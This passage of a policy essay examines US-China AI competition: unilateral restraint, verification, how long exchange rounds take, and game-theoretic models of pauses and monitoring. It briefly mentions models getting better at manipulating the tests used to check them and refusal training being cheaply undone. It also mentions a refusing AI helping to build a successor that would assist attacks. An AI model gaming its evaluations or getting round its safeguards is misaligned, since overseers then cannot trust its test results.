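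| Chinese draft export controls, October 2026 | It limits exports, not development | No | None was due |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | No | Only by implication | Trump opposed global rules the same month |
| American rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | No; it restricts China | No | None was due |
| Understanding on military operations, November 2026 | Somewhat, if both keep to it | Both sides agreed to it together, by Bessent's account | Neither can easily check |

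### Promising not to use powerful AI against a rival

Restraint other than slowing down might also make the rivalry safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its proposals do not involve slowing AI development, and the paper explicitly sets aside refraining from building superintelligence and deliberately keeping countries' AI capabilities in balance.

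Patell and Guest want to reduce the danger of a preventive attack. Some writers think that the first country with powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. It might even be able to disarm a rival's nuclear forces. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible. But a government that expects to be at America's mercy in two years may prefer to fight now, even at the risk of nuclear war.

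A promise alone would not reassure such a government, for reasons they work out in a simple model. Suppose that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a government loses 10 in reputation if it breaks a public promise. Both kinds of government would make the promise, because it stops the rival from attacking. The aggressive one would later break it for a net gain of 90, and would keep it only if the loss in reputation were at least 100. Accepting a loss up front works no better, since an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack and would accept the loss too.

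In Kydd's terms, the main issue is permanent domination, and Congress is unlikely to approve a first step large enough, relative to those stakes, to show that the United States is trustworthy. A rival also has to worry that American intentions will change, either because voters elect a different president or because leaders who never wanted domination start to want it once it becomes possible.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Together, these give a 20% chance of disaster. If the rival rates the harm from disaster at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 15, it attacks whenever the chance of disaster is above 15%. Lowering only the last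 estimate, from 80% to 50%, reduces the chance of disaster to 12.5%, and the rival does not attack. So the United States might need to make its rivals only somewhat more confident that it would not use a decisive advantage against them.

Patell and Guest recommend combining many measures, because each is weak alone. The diplomatic measures include regular official talks and informal talks between scholars and former officials, which would give a rival some evidence of American aims and show Washington whether its assurances were working. They accept that a state can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean.

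Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Limits built into chips might one day stop models from gaining particularly threatening abilities, but the technology may need several more years of work. Both ideas are vulnerable because developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. An AI system that refuses to help with an attack might also help build a successor that would assist with one.

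The institutional proposals are more ordinary, and some could start soon:

- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons in secret programmes that only a handful of legislators hear about.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. It could also close the loopholes that let presidents delay telling it about covert action.

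These changes would make it harder for a president to use a sudden advantage without anyone objecting. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire, because a rival might conclude that the weapons are nearly ready.

Patell and Guest also discuss stronger commitments that they consider far outside current politics. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy the chips after an American attack. Another idea is weapons that physically can't fire until someone else has fired.

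Patell and Guest's work matters for slowing AI races because fear of domination is a strong reason to race. If the Chinese government believed American assurances, it could reciprocate a pause that it would otherwise think dangerous. The effect would be indirect, though, and Patell and Guest leave open how China could make a matching commitment.

### What Kennedy and Bush did not face

Kennedy and Bush could order their governments to stop testing weapons or withdraw them. Trump has no such chain of command over OpenAI or Google, and his adviser David Sacks says the companies set the pace themselves. Rivals may not distinguish between the companies' decisions and the government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. So Beijing might credit Washington with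 a company's voluntary pause, which would help, but it could also blame Washington if a company refused to pause.

Several companies in each country are at or near the frontier, so a government would have to hold all of them back to pause AI development nationwide. If three American developers stopped and a fourth carried on, Beijing could not easily tell whether the fourth was defying Washington or working with it. A government could avoid this problem by promising something smaller, such as a delay by one named company, and leaving the rest for later rounds.

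Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so an American company that delays a model gives its customers a reason to switch to a free Chinese one. Brookings lists open models among the issues the dialogue has to settle. However, publication is the easiest part of Chinese AI for outsiders to observe, so Beijing could also hold back releases as a form of restraint that Washington could check.

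The hardest obstacle is the belief that the winner of the race will stay ahead for good. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union thought in 1963 that another series of atmospheric tests would settle the Cold War, and by 1991 both had more warheads than they wanted. Trump evidently thinks AI is different. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10 and mutual restraint at 4. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects only 2 from a race and prefers mutual restraint. Above 70%, it prefers the race. A leader who is confident enough of winning is therefore in the deadlock described earlier, where reassurance about the rival cannot help.

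As in the earlier assurance game, the reply is that the winner may lose control of what it built. A government that thinks this likely should value winning at much less than 10. If it values winning at 5 and losing still at −10, even a 90% chance of winning has an expected value of only 3.5, and restraint is better again. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, hopes that Chinese developers working on the same problems will reach the same conclusion, which would make mutual slowing easy. "Easy" seems optimistic, but evidence about loss of control could change what both governments want, which goodwill alone could not do for a government that expects to win.

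### A pact that needs no trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but she thinks they already agree that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe, and that this is enough to start with.

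Under her proposal, the two countries would agree beforehand on warning signs instead of negotiating how fast AI should advance. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating the tests used to check them, or an unusual jump in chip use. When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, each country would slow or pause particular kinds of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

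An agreement to slow down once warning signs appear fits a prisoner's dilemma better than GRIT does, because it relies on deterring cheating and not on changing either side's view of the other's intentions. A leader who opposes slowing down today could also sign it, since it requires nothing until the warning signs appear.

But the country that is ahead would probably reach the warning signs first. The United States would then have to slow down while China, still below the threshold, caught up, unless the pact bound both countries whenever either one reached a warning sign. China might refuse such a pact because it would preserve the American lead. Most of the warning signs also appear inside companies, where only people like the evaluators at Anthropic could see them. The two governments have not yet said publicly what counts as a serious incident, so they are far from agreeing on when to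 stop.

Some Chinese scholars prefer a more modest start. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. Another argument from Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, is that a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic and the two sides should stick to narrow problems they share. These include methods for testing models, joint exercises, and ways to report incidents, so that nobody mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Bessent similarly says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

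Steps like these would make accidents less dangerous, and officials who have worked together on small problems may find a larger one easier. But the American and Soviet governments opened their hotline in 1963 and kept building warheads for decades.

### Three possible first steps

Either government could start using the incident channel before the other is ready. It would name the responsible office, publish a list of what it will report and how quickly, and then report the next qualifying incident whether or not the other side did the same. This follows most of Osgood's rules because the government would announce the step, carry it out unconditionally at little risk to its defences, and could later widen the list from break-ins to near misses. The rival could check reports about its own systems, but not whether the government had hidden an incident that stayed inside a company. The main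 weakness is that a hostile government could easily do the same, so its response would be weak evidence of its intentions, and AI development would not slow in either country.

China could postpone the open release of one strong model. Beijing would name the model and its developer beforehand, announce that the weights would stay private for, say, 60 days of safety testing, and invite the United States to delay one of its own releases or offer some other restraint. Anyone could check that the weights had not appeared, and the developer could publish them at once if the United States did not respond. The delay would also be a bigger sacrifice than a statement by Xi, because Chinese companies use open models to win customers abroad. It would have the same weaknesses as any postponed release, though publishing a test result before the delay would help to show that the model was finished.

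The United States could postpone a training run. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model until January. The government could ask it to wait another month, persuade one or two competitors to delay a named run for the same period, and invite Beijing to arrange something similar. Of the three steps, only this one would slow AI development. The companies could resume within days and would keep all their chips and existing models, so the United States would give up little of its defence. But the step fails Osgood's rule that a rival should be able to check what was done, unless Beijing accepts the word of American evaluators or both countries admit evaluators from somewhere else. Trump would also have to reverse his position, and because he says that whoever wins AI wins, he would have trouble convincing anyone that the pause was sincere.

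Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Either could report an incident first without taking back anything he has said.

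## Does AI progress leave time for a step-by-step exchange?

There is probably time for a short exchange of two or three rounds, provided the two sides arrange verification before they start. Osgood's version, in which one side keeps making small offers while a suspicious rival decides whether to respond, may well take too long.

### How long one round takes

A round has five stages. The initiator announces a step, the rival notices it, decides what to do and answers, and the initiator checks the answer. The two Cold War successes and the two best exchanges between AI companies give a rough idea of how long the stages take.

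| First move | Time to an answer | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's speech, 10 June 1963 | 5 days to the Soviet halt in bomber production, 56 days to a signed treaty | Instruments that both sides already had could detect tests in the air |
| Bush's withdrawals, 27 September 1991 | 8 days | The two governments never arranged any |
| Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, 12 September 2026 | Hours to OpenAI's promise, 65 days to its signed agreements | Outsiders can confirm the agreements, but evaluators need weeks to learn much |
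| OpenAI's loss record, 22 November 2026 | 12 days | Each company measures loss on its own private code |

In the last case, Kaplan (2026) said explicitly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind" when he published Anthropic's curve.

These exchanges all got an answer, so they show how fast a willing rival can move. Reagan didn't match Gorbachev's testing pause in the 19 months it lasted, and Washington never formally replied to Putin's offer on New START. Decisions can also take much longer when a leader needs a legislature's approval. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

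Checking looks like the slowest stage. It was quick in 1963 only because Kennedy limited his pledge to tests that the Soviets could already detect, after five years of argument about the rest. METR took 11 weeks to examine whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, even though the company had invited it in. If an answer takes 12 days and a check takes 11 weeks, one round lasts about three months.

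### How much happens in three months

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in a three-month round of the exchange as it previously did in 21 months.

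The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation for the steep stretch of progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human work and used chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one. If gw is right, the steep stretch should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

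METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence on whether AI itself is causing the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

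What the company's staff say points the same way. They informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers could go with only a doubling in overall progress:

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows as before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double.
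- Better methods need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which would leave room for four rounds at most.

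The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a good objection to this extrapolation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of OpenAI's models also doubled, in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Both jumps may have come from the same technique, in which case Anthropic's would be a one-off. METR's reasons for crediting AI might settle this, but Anthropic redacted them.

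### What the lead allows

In his September essay, as summarised in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. He thinks such projects would run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent, and that China could come to dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks.

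On this claim, the size of the lead limits how many steps the leader can take without rivals reciprocating. Suppose the lead is 26 weeks and a round takes 13. A leader that halts all frontier work uses up its lead after two unanswered rounds. A leader that slows by a quarter loses a little over three weeks a round, so its lead lasts eight rounds, but those take two years.

If the rival matches a step, the initiator keeps its lead, because both sides slow. The size of the lead therefore limits how long an initiator can wait for the rival to respond, but has much less bearing on how long a mutual slowdown can last. This is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown needs China's participation.

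The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an article in *The Decoder*, describes two scenarios from Anthropic. If Washington closes loopholes in chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, the lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. If it doesn't, China reaches near-parity. With rounds of 13 weeks, the larger lead would leave time for four to eight complete halts, while near-parity would leave time for none. The 12-to-24-month range is a forecast, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies behind it.

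In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks this way of counting understates how much room the US has to slow down. Parrack accepts that the American research lead is only a few months, but puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. One leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American developer could then slow down, spend the spare chips on safety and security, and still keep up. This could fail if China pooled its compute or if export controls broke down.

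Parrack also warns that a lead could vanish overnight if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets. Bauschard makes the more basic objection that a country can be ahead on benchmarks but behind in robotics or factories, so a lead measured in months may not reflect anything that decides a war. He adds that a very large lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to deter. A country that seeks a larger lead to give itself more room for restraint may therefore frighten the rival it hopes will reciprocate.

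### Agreements with a clock

Even if a rival appears to reciprocate, the initiator must be able to react in time if the rival's restraint turns out to be false. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), calculates how much time that is by modeling a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which account for 81% of its progress at the start.

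If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up. In a simplified model, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. The leader stays ahead for ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. If *δ* is about 13% and copying is initially 3.9 times as fast as research, the leader stays ahead for 12 months, twice the raw lead. Amodei's limit is therefore somewhat too strict in this model.

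But a leader that halts loses its lead after 12 months. A leader that only slows stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, though this leaves it a smaller margin for later. Some domestic rules backfire. If a country makes its researchers use a model that is some months old, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, its own risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. But if the follower races, the worldwide risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

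A mutual pause reduces risk more than a pause by the leader alone, but the difference is small in the first year. With safety research continuing, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide risk from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause cuts it to 27%. The rival's cooperation matters because the leader can't extend the pause alone, while a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk to 7%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI somehow ends the danger for everyone, for instance by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%.

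Each country is still tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, each side gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer, 1.0 from a race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If the other side catches a cheater in time, both end up racing, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The less time there is to catch a cheater, the more monitoring the two sides need each month to reach 32%, and neither will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement is worthwhile only if they have at least 6.89 months to respond, which Gan calls the critical window.

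During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. The visible gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarts can catch up faster because it has more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.89 by month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Doubling that price rules it out from the start, as does giving the follower as much compute as the leader.

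Suppose a pause lasts three years, the lead is six months, and two possible leaders differ only in how fast they react. One detects a secret advance after ten months and restarts at once. The other needs 11 weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, plus a month to decide and restart, or about 3.5 months in total.

| When the follower cheats | Its catch-up time | Leader reacts after 10 months | Leader reacts after 3.5 months |
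|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months | 2.0 months to spare | 8.5 months to spare |
| Month 6 | 10.3 months | 0.3 months to spare | 6.8 months to spare |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4 months too late | 5.1 months to spare |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 2.9 months too late | 3.6 months to spare |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 4.3 months too late | 2.2 months to spare |

The slower leader's system is good enough when the pause begins but useless a year later, though nothing visible has changed. The faster leader is in time throughout. But METR was working inside a cooperative company, so a government looking for a hidden programme would need luck to do as well as METR.

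Gan says the values are illustrative, so the dates mean little by themselves. Deterrence here makes cheating unprofitable only on average, and at the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time. The cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. When Gan puts the scenario's own, much higher risks into the game, the threat to restart isn't believable at first, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

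The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. It matters for GRIT because growth in compute shortens the time to react, so a year spent on small, friendly steps that don't limit chip installation makes each later step riskier. A limit on new compute would slow the loss of reaction time, although it is one of the harder steps to agree on or undo.

### What governments could lose by waiting

Delay may also leave governments without the means to restrain AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that later decide to stop AI development will still be able to. He considers a system in which states prohibit training above a set amount of compute and gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres. He lists 15 ways to lose that option and sorts them by how easily a government could reverse them.

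Political failures are among the easier ones to reverse, since a state that refuses inspections can change its mind. Widely scattered chips would be difficult to track down again, and better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, after two years it would take about 11,000 at the low rate and about 28 at the high one. Inspectors could find a cluster of 11,000 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 28.

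Completing a model is another point of no return. Training may need tens of thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model, and a developer can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that because nobody can tell in advance when these points will arrive, governments should act early, while tracking chips and their production still costs relatively little. He wants them to preserve the option to halt, whether or not they think a halt is justified now.

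He doubts that a country can hold back alone for long, since it risks falling behind, and thinks sustained restraint requires international verification. But much of what he recommends, such as keeping track of chips, could be a unilateral first step that slows nobody down and makes a later promise easier to check.

### Why speed may favour small steps now

Fast progress can be a reason to start immediately with whatever is possible. An early signal, such as the pause Lifland wants, leaves more time for the reply. In Gan's model, too, the time to react is longest at the beginning. A steadier pace might also lose little or no time if it avoided setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

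Alexander's point that a month of lead is worth more near the end is a strong reason against long unanswered halts, but a weaker one against steps that use up almost no lead, such as publishing a loss curve or admitting evaluators. By Kydd's reasoning, though, steps that sacrifice so little reveal little about a rival's intentions.

They are more useful for shortening the rounds that follow. If evaluators were already in place at both companies, with an agreed question to answer, and could check a pause in two weeks instead of 11, a round would take about four weeks. A 26-week lead would then cover six unanswered halts instead of two. OpenAI and Anthropic have part of this arrangement in place. Washington and Beijing have announced no such arrangement, so an exchange between them would have to begin with the slowest stage.
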